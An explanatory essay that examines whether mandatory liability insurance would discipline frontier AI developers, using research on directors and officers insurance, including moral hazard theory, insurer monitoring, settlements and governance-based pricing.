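# What directors and officers insurance reveals about whether insurers would discipline AI developers

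## The claim about AI insurance and the background needed to test it

Liability insurance pays the damages that a person or company owes to someone else. Drivers carry it in case they hit a pedestrian, and surgeons in case an operation goes wrong. Directors and officers insurance is liability insurance that covers lawsuits, usually by shareholders, against a company, its directors or its senior managers (the "officers") over how they ran the business. American corporations began to buy it widely in the 1960s. Baker and Griffith reported in *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007) that nearly all public corporations had it.

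Some legal scholars and people in the insurance business now want governments to require frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, to carry liability insurance for the harm their systems do. The insurance is meant to compensate victims and to prevent harm. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to charge reckless developers more, inspect them, and withhold cover until they fix what is wrong. Trout (2025) calls this "regulation by insurance" in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

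The idea that insurers discipline their customers is much older than AI, and directors and officers insurance is a difficult test of it. Its insurers have paid for corporate misconduct for decades. The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed the people who sell this insurance and found that insurers did not monitor the companies they covered. Summaries of the research often omit their other finding, that underwriters, who decide whom to cover and at what price, looked closely at how a company was governed before offering a quote.

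### What the advocates claim

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, gives a clear recent version of the argument in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), an essay published in the magazine AI Frontiers in July 2026. He criticizes a rival scheme in which the government licenses private auditors and AI developers choose and pay the auditor that certifies them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill then before the US House of Representatives, would have the largest developers hire auditors of this kind. Weil expects these auditors to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop around for the agency that would rate them favorably.

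An insurer, on his account, differs because a wrong assessment costs it money. It loses money on claims if it charges a developer too little, and loses the developer to a competitor if it charges too much. Its capital also stays at risk for as long as the policy runs, so it has reason to keep watching the developer, and it can make continued cover depend on fixing safety problems. A mandate would therefore give an outside party a financial reason to assess the developer accurately, keep checking it, and demand fixes.

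Under Weil's proposal, policies would run for a year and cover the developer as a whole. Insurers would set premiums from what they can see before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety evaluations and the scale of deployment. A new frontier training run, or a decision to publish a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would charge more where the risk remained unclear, so a developer could save money by making its systems easier to examine. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not have to judge which models are safe.

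*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Cristian Trout, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, makes a similar case and proposes a wider role for insurers that includes writing safety standards and paying for safety research. All three have a commercial stake in this argument. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops standards, audits and risk models for insurers of AI, and Trout consults for it.

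Neither Weil nor Trout thinks the effect is automatic. Weil writes that bearing risk is "necessary for good verification, but it is not sufficient". He concedes that the most extreme catastrophes would barely affect the premium, since no insurer could pay for them. Trout notes that insurance weakens the customer's reason to take care, while the insurer's own efforts encourage care. When the insurer's efforts outweigh the weakened incentive, Trout calls the result a "net regulatory effect", compared with liability alone. Trout says it is undisputed that insurers sometimes achieve this. Scholars disagree about how often, how strongly and under what conditions they do, so the useful question about AI is whether its insurers would operate under the right conditions.

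### How insurance changes the incentive to take care

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the standard theory in a series of articles that began with *On Liability and Insurance* (1982). The core of it fits in one line. A firm spends an amount *x* on precautions. The chance of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises, though each further dollar buys less safety than the one before. An accident costs its victims *L*, and the law makes the firm pay. A firm that bears the whole loss picks the *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

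*x + p(x)L*

As an invented example, let the loss be $1,000 million and let *p(x)* = 0.1/(1 + *x*), with *x* in millions of dollars. A firm that spends nothing then has a 10% risk of an accident. Spending $1 million lowers the risk to 5%, and spending $9 million lowers it to 1%.

In the first case, a firm with no insurance and plenty of money minimises *x* + 100/(1 + *x*). It spends on care until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected damages, which happens when (1 + *x*)² = 100, so *x* = 9. Its total cost is $19 million, with $9 million for care and $10 million in expected damages. Because the firm bears every cost it creates, this is also the best outcome for everyone together.

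Now give the firm assets of only $160 million. Economists and lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof: it cannot pay the full damages it might owe. A court can order it to pay a billion dollars, but it can lose no more than it has, so it minimises *x* + *p(x)* × 160 and stops at *x* = 3. The risk of an accident is 2.5%. The firm's own cost is just $7 million, while the harm its victims can expect comes to $25 million, of which they would recover $4 million. (The sums leave spending on care out of the $160 million that victims can reach, a simplification that Shavell makes too.)

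Now suppose that the law requires this firm to buy full cover, and that the insurer charges every customer the same premium because it cannot tell careful ones from careless ones. The firm no longer gains anything by spending money on care, so it spends nothing and the risk rises to 10%. This weakening of care is called moral hazard. An insurer that expects it must charge $100 million to break even. Victims now receive full compensation, but accidents are four times as likely as when the firm had no insurance.

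In the last case, the insurer can observe care and charges a premium of *p(x)* × 1,000, so every improvement in safety lowers the firm's premium. The firm faces the same sum as the rich uninsured firm and also chooses *x* = 9.

| Situation (amounts in $ million) | The firm minimises | Care, *x* | Chance of accident | Cost to the firm | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, can pay in full | *x + p(x)* × 1,000 | 9 | 1% | 19 | 19 |
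| Uninsured, assets of 160 | *x + p(x)* × 160 | 3 | 2.5% | 7 | 28 |
| Full cover, flat premium | *x* + 100 | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Full cover, premium follows care | *x + p(x)* × 1,000 | 9 | 1% | 19 | 19 |

A mandate can thus cut the risk from 2.5% to 1% or raise it to 10%, depending on what the insurer can see and whether it acts on that information. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds more generally that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe care. When they cannot, it may do worse than simply requiring firms to own a certain amount before they engage in the activity. Shavell also identifies a smaller problem, which is that paying the premium reduces what the buyer has to lose. A person with $100,000 who pays $10,000 for insurance has only $90,000 left at stake.

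The example also shows why advocates want a law instead of waiting for the market. The judgment-proof firm's costs are $7 million without insurance and $19 million with the best policy on offer, so it will not buy insurance voluntarily. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person who owns $30,000 and might owe $100,000. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for protection against losses that this person would never have borne. Weil applies the argument to AI developers, whose worst accidents could cost far more than the companies would fetch in liquidation.

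Insurance also affects whether a firm enters the business at all. If the activity is worth $15 million to the judgment-proof firm, it goes ahead, even though care and expected harm together come to $28 million. If it faced a total bill of $19 million, it would stay out. Weil accepts this consequence. If a developer slows down or changes course because it cannot afford the premium, he sees that as a sign that the system works. But Shavell points out that some firms whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks will lack the cash to pay the premium in advance, and a strict mandate keeps them out too.

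Most of this depends on insurers being able to observe care, and some kinds of care are far easier to observe than others. Shavell's 1986 article gives the example of an electric utility with a nuclear plant. An insurer can easily verify that the utility has installed a safety device. But it may have no good way to tell how well the utility trains its operators, in which case the utility has less reason to train them well once it is insured.

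An insurer that cannot observe how much care a customer takes can still use a cruder incentive. It can make the customer bear part of any loss, called the retention or deductible. If the firm under the flat premium has to bear the first $40 million of any loss, it spends $1 million on care, which lowers the risk from 10% to 5%. A premium tied to care would lower the risk to 1%.

A policy's limit, the most it will pay, can also weaken the firm's incentive to take precautions. If the same accident would do $100 billion of damage and the insurer has promised to pay at most $1 billion, the insurer bases the premium on the $1 billion. Even if the insurer can see exactly how careful the firm is, the firm spends a little under $10 million on precautions, although the full damage would justify spending $99 million. This arithmetic is behind Weil's concession about extreme catastrophes.

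These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, and Shavell shows that this strengthens the incentive to take care. With the numbers used here, an uninsured firm with more than $250 million would take full care under a negligence rule, even though $250 million is only a quarter of the loss.

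### Four things an insurer has to do

The theory does not guarantee that a real insurer will behave like the one in the last row of the table. The advocates' claim holds only if a real insurer does four things.

1. Select its customers. It turns away applicants whose conduct is too dangerous, or at least makes them work to get cover.
2. Price by risk. A careless customer pays more than a careful one, and the gap is wide enough for the customer to notice.
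3. Monitor, or set conditions. It checks conduct while the policy is in force, or requires particular safeguards before it will sell or renew.
4. Control claims. It contests bad claims, holds down costs, and refuses to pay for conduct that the policy excludes, so that the worst offenders do not pass their losses on.

Baker and Griffith list nearly the same activities for directors and officers insurers, but count selection and pricing as one. The argument for monitoring is the least obvious, because the insurer has already collected the premium. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two law professors writing for the Cato Institute, a think tank, argue that prevention benefits the insurer at that stage because it bears every covered loss and so saves money whenever the customer avoids one. Trout adds research into safer technology and lobbying for stricter rules, which both reach beyond any single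 policy.

An insurer need not do well on all four. A large enough difference in price could replace much of the inspection, because customers would look for improvements on their own. Strict inspections could also make up for crude pricing. But an insurer that neither bases its prices on customers' conduct nor checks that conduct is the flat-premium insurer in the example, and a law that sends it more customers would make accidents more likely.

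### How directors and officers insurance works

Most of the serious claims under these policies come from shareholders, and a typical one starts with a misleading statement. For example, a company overstates its sales, and people buy its shares at an inflated price. When the truth comes out, the price drops and those buyers sue together in what American law calls a securities class action. Less commonly, shareholders bring a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf for harm done to it.

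Directors and officers (D&O) insurers face infrequent and sometimes very large losses. Baker and Griffith put a public company's chance of facing a shareholder class action at about 2% a year in the mid-2000s. The economic consultancy NERA counted 207 federal securities class actions in 2025, with a median settlement of $17 million (reported in PropertyCasualty360, 2026). The ten largest settlements made up more than half of the $2.9 billion total. *D&O Liability and Coverage* (2026), from the American law firm Hinshaw, counts 118 new suits in the first six months of 2026, ahead of the previous year's pace.

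A standard policy for a public company contains three coverages, called Sides A, B and C. Side A protects individual directors and officers when the company cannot pay for them, because it is bankrupt or the law forbids it. The main example of the legal bar, according to the broker Woodruff Sawyer's guide *D&O Looking Ahead to 2026* (2025), is the settlement of derivative suits in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Otherwise, the company normally pays its directors' legal bills and settlements, and Side B repays the company. Side C covers the company's own liability when shareholders sue it directly. All three usually draw on a single limit, the broker Gallagher explains, so a large claim against the company leaves less money for its directors.

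Baker and Griffith suspect that most outsiders think of Side A when they think of directors and officers insurance. Sides B and C protect the company's own money.

The three sides differ in their retentions, which matters for incentives. Sides B and C carry one, so the company bears the first part of a loss. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) tells directors that with a higher retention, the company pays more after a claim but generally gets a lower premium. Side A typically has no retention. In a 2005 survey by the consultancy Tillinghast, which Baker and Griffith use throughout, 98% of the American buyers reported none on the individuals' cover. Companies chose whether to take part, so the exact percentage deserves some caution, but Baker and Griffith also describe the practice as typical.

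The people whose decisions cause the lawsuits therefore had almost no money of their own at stake, as long as the policy's limit was high enough and no exclusion applied. Baker and Griffith cite research by the law professor Bernard Black and two colleagues, who found a single case since 1980 in which outside directors (those who are not company executives) paid personally after a trial. A lawsuit still takes up a director's time, causes worry and perhaps harms their reputation, and no policy covers those. But any financial deterrent has to work through the insurer, because the insurer pays the claim.

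The fraud exclusion, a clause that removes losses from deliberate fraud or illegal personal gain from the cover, should keep out the worst conduct. Its effect depends on its wording. Some policies let the insurer refuse payment if fraud has "in fact" occurred. Others require a "final adjudication", meaning a court must first rule that the fraud took place. Buyers push for the second wording. Courts seldom make that ruling, because nearly all shareholder suits end in a settlement or a dismissal.

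A dispute over the fruit company Dole shows that directors and officers insurance can pay out even after a court has found fraud. Dole's chief executive, David Murdock, bought out the other shareholders in 2013. A Delaware court found that he and a colleague had committed fraud in the deal and awarded about $148 million. Former shareholders then brought a separate federal class action that relied on those findings, and Dole settled it for $74 million. One of Dole's insurers, RSUI, went to court to avoid paying, but it lost in the Delaware Supreme Court's *RSUI Indemnity Co. v. Murdock* (2021) and owed its full $10 million. The policy excluded losses from "any deliberately criminal or fraudulent act", as quoted by the law firm Carlton Fields. According to the case summary by the legal research service Midpage, the judges held that this exclusion required a final ruling of fraud in the same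 suit for which Dole wanted payment, and the class action had settled without one. The court also held that Delaware's public policy does not forbid insurance for fraud.

Few insurers will take on all of a large company's risk, so the company buys a stack of policies from different insurers, called a tower. The primary insurer, at the bottom, pays first. Each excess insurer above it pays only after the policy beneath has run out. Dole's tower had at least nine layers. RSUI was in the eighth excess layer and owed nothing until the insurers below it had paid $75 million, according to Hunton's *Delaware Issues Landmark Decision Supporting D&O Coverage for Fraud*.

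The primary insurer has the closest relationship with the company. Excess insurers typically copy its terms and set only their own limit and price. They charge less the higher they sit in the tower, because a loss is less likely to reach them. Specialist brokers put the tower together, carry information between the company and the insurers, and negotiate the wording, since the industry has no standard form. In 2005, AIG and Chubb collected 53% of all American premiums for directors and officers insurance.

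That year, in the market where Baker and Griffith's interviewees worked, companies worth more than $10 billion bought coverage limits averaging about $158 million, with a median of $125 million. Companies worth between $400 million and $1 billion averaged about $28 million. Most policies had limits of $10 million or less, and few insurers would offer more than $25 million. At $10 million per policy, a company worth more than $10 billion would have needed sixteen policies to reach the average limit, and no one insurer would have covered more than a small share of a full loss.

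The Baldwin Group's *2026 Directors & Officers Benchmarking Report* (2026), which the broker produced with the stock exchange operator Nasdaq, covers more than 250 public companies of all sizes and finds mean total limits of $66 million and a median of $35 million. The mean was $33 million a year earlier, but the broker attributes the increase to more large companies taking part. Most firms in the new sample are smaller than the large companies measured in 2005, so these figures do not show that large companies now buy less cover. Woodruff Sawyer reports that 98% of its public-company clients renewed with the same or a lower retention in the first half of 2025, so insurers were not then using retentions to shift more of the risk back to their customers.

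### Why this line is a fair first test

If economic theory is right about insurers, directors and officers insurers should supervise their customers. Baker and Griffith's *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), the companion to their study of pricing, gives three reasons to expect this. First, monitoring would let the insurer manage moral hazard. Second, it would give shareholders a better reason to pay the premium. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they have little need of a policy that spreads the risk of a lawsuit against one of them, but they would benefit from a service that improved management. Third, an insurer that pays when its own advice fails is a more credible adviser than a consultant who does not.

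The practical circumstances also look favourable, because the insurers are large and experienced, the claims are big enough to justify some effort, and companies already disclose a great deal about themselves. The conduct at issue is the honesty and judgment of managers, which is much closer to the training of Shavell's reactor operators than to the installation of a safety device. Much of what an insurer would want to know about an AI developer is similar, such as whether staff report problems or whether a worrying test result delays a release.

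Directors and officers insurance differs from the proposed AI insurance in two ways. No general law requires companies to buy it, whereas the AI proposals rely on mandatory coverage. The losses involved also fall on a company's own investors, while an AI accident could injure strangers. If directors and officers insurers have a poor record of disciplining companies, then having money at risk has not been enough to make them act as supervisors. That would not prove that AI insurers must fail, but advocates would have to explain what a mandate for AI developers would change.

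## Checking for monitoring: what directors and officers insurers do after selling a policy

In *The Missing Monitor*, Baker and Griffith examined whether insurers supervise the companies they cover. They found that after selling a policy, the insurer did not monitor how managers ran the business, and when shareholders sued, it did not manage the cost of the defense. In theory, insurers should have supervised these companies because doing so would limit moral hazard and give shareholders something worth paying for, and because an adviser that pays for its own mistakes is easier to trust.

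Supervision of this kind is common elsewhere in finance. Bank loans come with covenants, which are promises about the borrower's conduct that last as long as the debt does. Property insurers set conditions too. Sammy Antar, whose cousin Eddie ran the fraudulent electronics chain Crazy Eddie, once asked Kevin LaCroix, a veteran of the directors and officers business, why its insurers did nothing similar. LaCroix recounts this on his industry blog, The D&O Diary, in *Why Aren't D&O Insurers Better Corporate Governance Monitors* (2006). According to Verstein's *Changing Guards* (2022), the law professor Joseph Grundfest remarked in 2002 that insurers could easily refuse to cover a company unless it hired an auditor they had approved, but did not do so.

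### The people Baker and Griffith interviewed

The articles on monitoring and on pricing come from one research project, and the pricing article describes its methods. Companies did not publish what they paid for this insurance or how much of it they bought, so Baker and Griffith held long, loosely structured interviews with 41 people in the trade between late 2004 and early 2006. Twenty-one were underwriters, from 14 companies, who worked on primary policies, excess policies or reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The rest were six brokers, four risk managers who bought the insurance for public corporations, four people who worked on claims, three actuaries, and three lawyers who advised companies on what to buy. Baker and Griffith promised confidentiality, recorded and transcribed the interviews, and gave the law review's editors copies of the transcripts to check. They also attended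 six industry conferences.

Baker and Griffith found their first interviewees through leaders of the Professional Liability Underwriting Society, a trade association, and then followed up names that those people suggested. Referrals tend to lead from one well-connected person to another, so the 41 interviews could easily have missed a small insurer with unusual practices. Baker and Griffith acknowledge that their sample was not random, that their sources were not unbiased, and that interviews of this kind cannot show how common a practice is.

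The interviews are much better evidence of how the business normally works. AIG and Chubb dominated the market, and a few brokerage firms connected most buyers with most sellers, so if either insurer had been inspecting its customers, people throughout the market would have known. Baker and Griffith also spoke to both buyers and sellers, whose interests differ, and heard consistent accounts except where they note a disagreement. An underwriter who wants to impress a visiting professor has reason to exaggerate how closely the insurer watches its customers, so those who said they didn't watch at all were probably telling the truth.

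Enron and WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002 after enormous accounting frauds, and their shareholders' lawsuits were still producing settlements during the interviews. If large losses were enough to make insurers start monitoring, there should have been signs of it by then.

The findings on claims had less support at first, because only four of the 41 interviewees worked on claims. Baker and Griffith later filled that gap. According to a review in The D&O Diary, they interviewed more than 100 people, including lawyers who sue companies and lawyers who defend them, for their book *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), which combines three articles from the project.

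Baker's earlier interview research is also reassuring, because later data supported it. He had found that American injury lawyers mostly pursue insurance money rather than the defendant's own assets. A statistical study of malpractice claims in Texas later confirmed that doctors rarely paid anything themselves.

### Between the sale and the first claim

Underwriters asked searching questions before they quoted a price, but stopped asking them after the sale. The insurers did not make their customers adopt any measures to prevent lawsuits, and did not offer serious help to those who might have wanted it. The 2010 book, in a line that the law professor Amelia Miazad quotes, says that the insurers "do almost nothing to monitor the public corporations they insure".

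LaCroix agreed with Baker and Griffith that insurers provided no loss prevention, and he expected this to continue. His agreement is useful evidence because he disagrees with them about much else, including their claim that the insurance encourages misconduct. He was one of their interviewees, had worked for an insurer, and had recently become a broker when he responded to their article in 2006.

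LaCroix also knew of an exception from his own work. Early in his career, he headed an underwriting operation that offered advice on avoiding shareholder lawsuits along with its policies, as he describes in The D&O Diary's *A Critique of Requiring Mandatory D&O Insurer Rotation* (2020). His team wrote a loss prevention manual and employed people with enough experience to talk to senior executives. They hoped the advice would make their customers harder to sue and would attract careful companies.

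Lawyers and some executives admired the manual, but many buyers, perhaps most, cared only about the price. Competitors told buyers they could get the same insurance for less without having to "jump through a bunch of hoops." No competitor copied the program. As the claims came in, LaCroix concluded that it mattered more to choose the right customers, by industry, age and size, and to charge each enough. The program was expensive, and the operation eventually dropped it.

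Nobody knows whether the advice worked. LaCroix says the experiment arguably ended before he had enough data, but that he would struggle to show savings large enough to justify the cost. He gives no figures, so the only evidence is his recollection, although he had more reason than most to remember the program as a success. In 2006 he still believed insurance professionals should offer such services, and thought brokers might succeed where insurers had failed, but by 2020 he doubted the services would prevent enough lawsuits to pay for themselves.

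The experiment tested voluntary advice, which no customer had to follow to get or keep a policy. LaCroix calls the idea that his team could have required this "a fanciful notion utterly detached from reality". The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if every insurer imposed the same conditions and buyers had no alternative.

### Who runs the defense

An insurer that does not monitor its customers could still control claims once a customer is sued, but the policy's design makes this difficult.

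A car insurer has a duty to defend, which means that it hires the lawyer and decides how to respond when someone sues the driver. Directors and officers policies for public companies usually work by indemnity, so the company and its managers run their own defense and the insurer reimburses their reasonable costs. LexBlog's *5 Wishes for Securities Litigation Defense* (2016) explains that this lets the defendants choose the lawyer and the strategy, while the insurer has limited rights to take part in the main decisions. The insurer normally has to consent to the choice of lawyer. Some policies do include a duty to defend, a lawyer at Haynes Boone told Law360, but the policyholder typically chooses the lawyer.

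The defendants therefore hire lawyers whose bills, above the retention, are paid by the insurer. Baker and Griffith found that insurers had little control over these legal costs. The total was hard to establish because insurers' reports to regulators did not separate legal fees from settlements. At a conference they attended, lawyers and claims managers argued about the figure and agreed only that defense costs were equal to at least 25% of a typical class action settlement. One claims manager said that 50% or even 100% was becoming more common.

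The fees also use up the policy, because they come out of the same limit as the settlement. PropertyCasualty360's *Corralling D&O Defense Costs* (2008) warned that the insurance could turn into "a mere defense fund", and blamed defendants for failing to control their lawyers. The problem remained seventeen years later, when BakerHostetler's *A Guide to Defense Counsel Selection in Securities Class Actions* (2025) called inadequate insurance, drained by rising legal fees, the biggest risk that directors and officers face from these lawsuits. BakerHostetler is a law firm that wants companies to choose their lawyers differently, so it has a reason to overstate the danger. But neither source describes a market in which insurers control defense costs.

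### Why cases settle within the limits

Baker and Griffith found that insurers also had limited power over settlements, because shareholders' theoretical damages usually far exceeded the policy limits.

A hypothetical case shows how a company and its insurers can disagree about settling. Shareholders claim $500 million from a company with $50 million of insurance, and everyone agrees that they have a one in ten chance of winning the whole amount at trial. They offer to settle for $40 million. If the company refuses, it faces a 10% chance of paying the $450 million that its insurance does not cover, an expected cost of $45 million. If it accepts, it pays nothing beyond its retention. The insurers have the opposite incentive, because the settlement costs them $40 million, while a trial has an expected cost of $5 million plus legal fees, since they can never lose more than $50 million.

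| Expected cost, $ million, before legal fees and retention | Settle for 40 | Go to trial |
|---|---|---|
| Company and its managers | 0 | 45 |
| Insurers | 40 | 5 |
| Both together | 40 | 50 |

The company controls the defense and wants to settle, while the insurers would rather fight. Verstein, who teaches law at UCLA, writes that insurers agree to settle essentially every complaint that properly sets out a legal claim. He relies on Baker and Griffith's research but puts the point more strongly than they do. If he is right, the value of a case depends on the size of the policy as well as on what the managers did.

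The best-known figure on this subject comes from a 1997 article by the law professor James Cox, whom Baker and Griffith cite. Cox wrote that about 96% of securities class action settlements fell within typical insurance coverage, and that insurance was often the only source of the money. The 96% is a share of the number of settlements, though it is easily misread as the share of settlement dollars that insurers paid. It is also almost thirty years old. For 2004, Baker and Griffith cite a count in which more than 65% of settlements were below $10 million, at a time when even small public companies typically had over $20 million of cover.

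Companies seldom publish the information needed to calculate an up-to-date figure for the insurers' share. In their book, Baker and Griffith proposed that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, make companies disclose how much of each settlement and its defense costs their insurers paid. LaCroix supported the idea in his review, although he disliked their proposal that companies reveal their premiums and coverage limits.

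The 2025 figures in the previous section allow a rough estimate of how much of the settlements insurance covers. NERA's median settlement that year was $17 million, about half of the $35 million median limit in the Baldwin Group's sample of public companies. If legal costs equaled the settlement, the total would be $34 million, just within that limit. The ten largest settlements made up more than half of the $2.9 billion total, so they averaged over $145 million each, more than twice the sample's mean limit of $66 million. The companies in those cases probably had more insurance than average, and the two samples cover different companies. Even so, it seems likely that most settlements still fall within the limits and that insurers pay a noticeably smaller share of the total dollars than the old percentage might suggest.

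Individual directors very rarely pay from their own pockets. Black, Cheffins and Klausner, in *Outside Director Liability* (2006), found thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside directors of public companies had done so, whether after a trial or in a settlement. They did not expect the circumstances of most of these cases to recur at a company with an up-to-date policy.

### What happens to the fraud exclusion

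The Dole case showed that a settlement can keep the fraud exclusion from applying. The Haynes Boone lawyer told Law360 that a judgment rests on findings of fact, whereas after a settlement the insurer and the policyholder have to argue about whether the policy could have covered the claim and what the payment was for.

Neither side in the lawsuit has much reason to seek a ruling of fraud, because the defendants could lose their insurance and the shareholders could lose the easiest money to collect. A manager who has actually committed fraud has the strongest reason to settle early.

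Insurers can still use the exclusion as a bargaining tool. Baker and Griffith found that when the evidence of actual wrongdoing was stronger, insurers could push the defendants to contribute more to the settlement by threatening to dispute coverage. Of their findings on claims, this comes closest to discipline, since worse conduct can cost the company more. But they also found that insurers could do this only to a limited extent, and shareholders bear the cost of the company's contribution unless the managers have to pay it themselves.

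### Whether the lack of monitoring does harm

Baker and Griffith conclude that insurance without monitoring weakens the deterrent effect of shareholder lawsuits. LaCroix disagreed in 2006, arguing that managers do not think about their insurance when they decide how to behave. He said they worry about the SEC, prosecutors, and seeing their names in the newspaper next to the word "fraud", and no policy pays for any of that. He added that most want to follow the rules anyway.

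He has a point about prosecutors and reputation, which give managers reasons to behave that the insurance cannot remove. But his later review of the 2010 book in The D&O Diary undercuts the claim that the insurance makes no difference. In it, he endorsed requiring companies to pay part of every settlement themselves, because this would encourage them to avoid risky behavior. That implies companies are somewhat less careful when an insurer pays the whole amount.

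The disagreement is about how much harm the insurance does. Even on LaCroix's account, managers behave well because of regulators, reputation and conscience, not because of their insurer.

### What later writers found

Fifteen years after *The Missing Monitor*, Verstein came to the same conclusion as Baker and Griffith, writing that insurers put "essentially zero effort" into monitoring existing clients. He also cites figures from the broker Aon for 2012 to 2018, which show that 93% to 96% of clients stayed with the same insurer from one year to the next. He takes this as a sign that insurers do not drop bad customers.

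The Aon figures show that insurers and clients rarely part, but they are weaker evidence about monitoring. A company that reformed after its insurer threatened to leave would also count as a renewal, and some companies stay because they like their insurer's terms. In the 1980s, insurers commonly dropped customers or raised premiums steeply after a sudden increase in liability, according to research by the law professor Roberta Romano that Verstein cites. Verstein sees no indication that they still commonly withdraw in this way.

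LaCroix criticized a draft of Verstein's article at length in 2020. He wrote that nobody in the industry would recognize its picture of cozy, loyal relationships between insurers and their customers. But he agreed that insurers did not require loss prevention, and disputed only the article's explanation for this. He also did not claim that insurers were secretly monitoring their customers. LaCroix was a critic of the article with nearly forty years in the business, so his agreement makes it reasonable to treat the lack of required loss prevention as established for ordinary corporate governance, at least up to 2020.

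The main challenge comes from *D&O Insurers as Climate Governance Monitors* (Miazad, 2024), which argues that insurers have begun to monitor how boards handle climate risk. Miazad accepts that Baker and Griffith were right about the past but thinks that climate change gives insurers a new motive to monitor. Shareholders have started to sue directors over climate policy, which leads to claims on the directors' insurance. Unlike an accounting fraud at one company, climate disasters also produce claims on many other kinds of insurance at once and threaten the investments that provide part of insurers' income.

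Her evidence comes from interviews and roundtable discussions with insurance experts. She reports that insurers now raise climate risks in meetings with the companies they cover, and that environmental, social and governance (ESG) questions have become common in underwriting. She also describes the Marsh Initiative, a project that brings in law firms to help insurers assess ESG risks. She says companies value what insurers tell them and are willing to make reforms. She calls the new practices "nascent".

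Most of this is underwriting. Questions about a company's climate policy help an insurer decide whether to offer a policy and at what price, and the Marsh Initiative gives it better answers. Baker and Griffith had found that underwriters ask probing questions about governance, so a longer list of questions is compatible with their findings. The meetings about climate risk would count as monitoring only if the insurer used them to check whether the company had kept its promises, and acted when it had not.

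Miazad's interviews also deserve a little more suspicion than those in Baker and Griffith's earlier research. Baker and Griffith's interviewees described their own inactivity, which did them no credit. Miazad explains that regulators and investors were pressing the industry to take climate risk seriously, so the experts who described it to her had a reason to make modest changes sound bigger. For now, her evidence better supports the view that insurers ask more before they sell or renew a policy than the view that they supervise companies afterwards.

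Another difficulty with her theory is that even if climate damage costs an insurer a great deal, persuading one customer to cut its emissions will barely change the insurer's own losses, and competitors who did nothing would share any benefit. The insurer has a more immediate interest in avoiding climate lawsuits against that customer, but there it has the same reasons for and against monitoring as with any other shareholder suit.

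## Checking the price: how far premiums depend on governance

Directors and officers insurers do not monitor companies, but they could still discipline them by charging badly run ones much more. In *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, Baker and Griffith found that underwriters tried to do this, and that a company's governance had some effect on its premium. They could not say how large the effect was, and they gave several reasons to doubt that it was large enough to change how anyone ran a company.

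In The D&O Diary's *Corporate Governance and D & O Insurance* (2006), LaCroix wrote that the article did a "praiseworthy job" of explaining the industry and the outlines of underwriting.

### What underwriters look for

Every underwriter Baker and Griffith interviewed wanted to find better risks than their competitors did. The two researchers had expected some insurers to behave like index funds, which buy a little of everything and don't try to pick winners.

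Underwriters began with a long application form, and the company had to declare that its answers were true. They did their own research in regulatory filings, analysts' ratings and accounting studies. They also met senior managers, often the finance chief, under confidentiality agreements, so they heard things that investors did not. One risk manager recalled that the forms had once taken half an hour to fill out and now took a week. Since 1996, a leading insurer had kept a database of directors and officers whom shareholders had sued, which its top underwriter compared to a driving record.

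Much of this work concerned the company's finances. Shareholders rarely sue unless they have lost money, so the underwriter first estimates how likely the share price is to collapse. The insurer collects the same premium however well the company does, but can have to pay out the full policy limit if things go badly. Rapid growth, which investors like, therefore counts against a company that wants insurance.

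An underwriter can judge from a company's governance whether a fall in its share price is likely to come with evidence of wrongdoing. The people Baker and Griffith interviewed repeatedly described what they wanted to know as "culture" and "character."

They used "culture" to mean the incentives and constraints inside the company, written or unwritten. One broker described how trouble often starts. The head of a division has a bad quarter, so he brings in temporary workers to ship extra goods, which the company counts as sales. Business does not recover, so he starts shipping earlier the next quarter. In the third quarter, he cuts the reserve for returned goods and tells his accountant to send any questions to him. Head office finds out in the fourth quarter, when everything collapses.

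A board of independent directors could easily miss all of this. Underwriters therefore asked when the company counted a sale, who had to approve what, and how bad news reached senior managers. They also looked at executive pay. Shareholders can't sue just because a chief executive earns too much, but a board that agrees to every pay demand probably has little control over other things.

Character meant how likely top managers were to put their own interests ahead of the company's, given the chance. Underwriters watched for arrogance and an unusual appetite for risk. One asked a finance chief whether his company had ever polluted an aquifer. He replied, "It was a small aquifer," and went on to explain that the concentration was tiny and the fuss ridiculous. The underwriter concluded that he would argue with the law when he should be fixing the problem. An actuary thought a chief executive's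 speeding tickets, marriages and drinking could be more informative than the balance sheet.

Other worries were easier to defend. One underwriter described a company whose chief executive had promised 20% growth, though some staff could not see where it would come from. Somebody under such pressure might falsify the figures.

These are sensible things to ask about, but they are hard to measure. Baker and Griffith could not tell whether underwriters measured them well, and they point out that managers who can deceive their bosses and investors can probably deceive underwriters too. Underwriters also had little time for each company. One said that a stock analyst follows two dozen companies at most, while an underwriter might look at that many in a month.

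### From the assessment to a premium

The insurer starts pricing with a formula. According to Baker and Griffith, early formulas used the number of directors, and later ones used the company's assets. By the time of the interviews, all the insurers used market value, partly because the technology companies of the 1990s had few assets but very high share prices. Most insurers also included the company's industry, many included share price volatility and accounting ratios, and some included the company's age.

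The underwriter then raises or lowers the result with "debits" and "credits", and makes most of the judgments about governance at this step. One broker guessed that these adjustments could move the price by "plus or minus 40 percent", but that figure covers everything an underwriter might consider, including matters unrelated to governance.

An underwriter at an insurer with a highly quantitative model gave a narrower range, saying that a company with a very poor board score paid 10% to 20% more. The score came from the Corporate Library, a firm that graded companies' governance from A to F. Baker and Griffith also report discounts and surcharges of up to 15% based on the Corporate Library's governance score.

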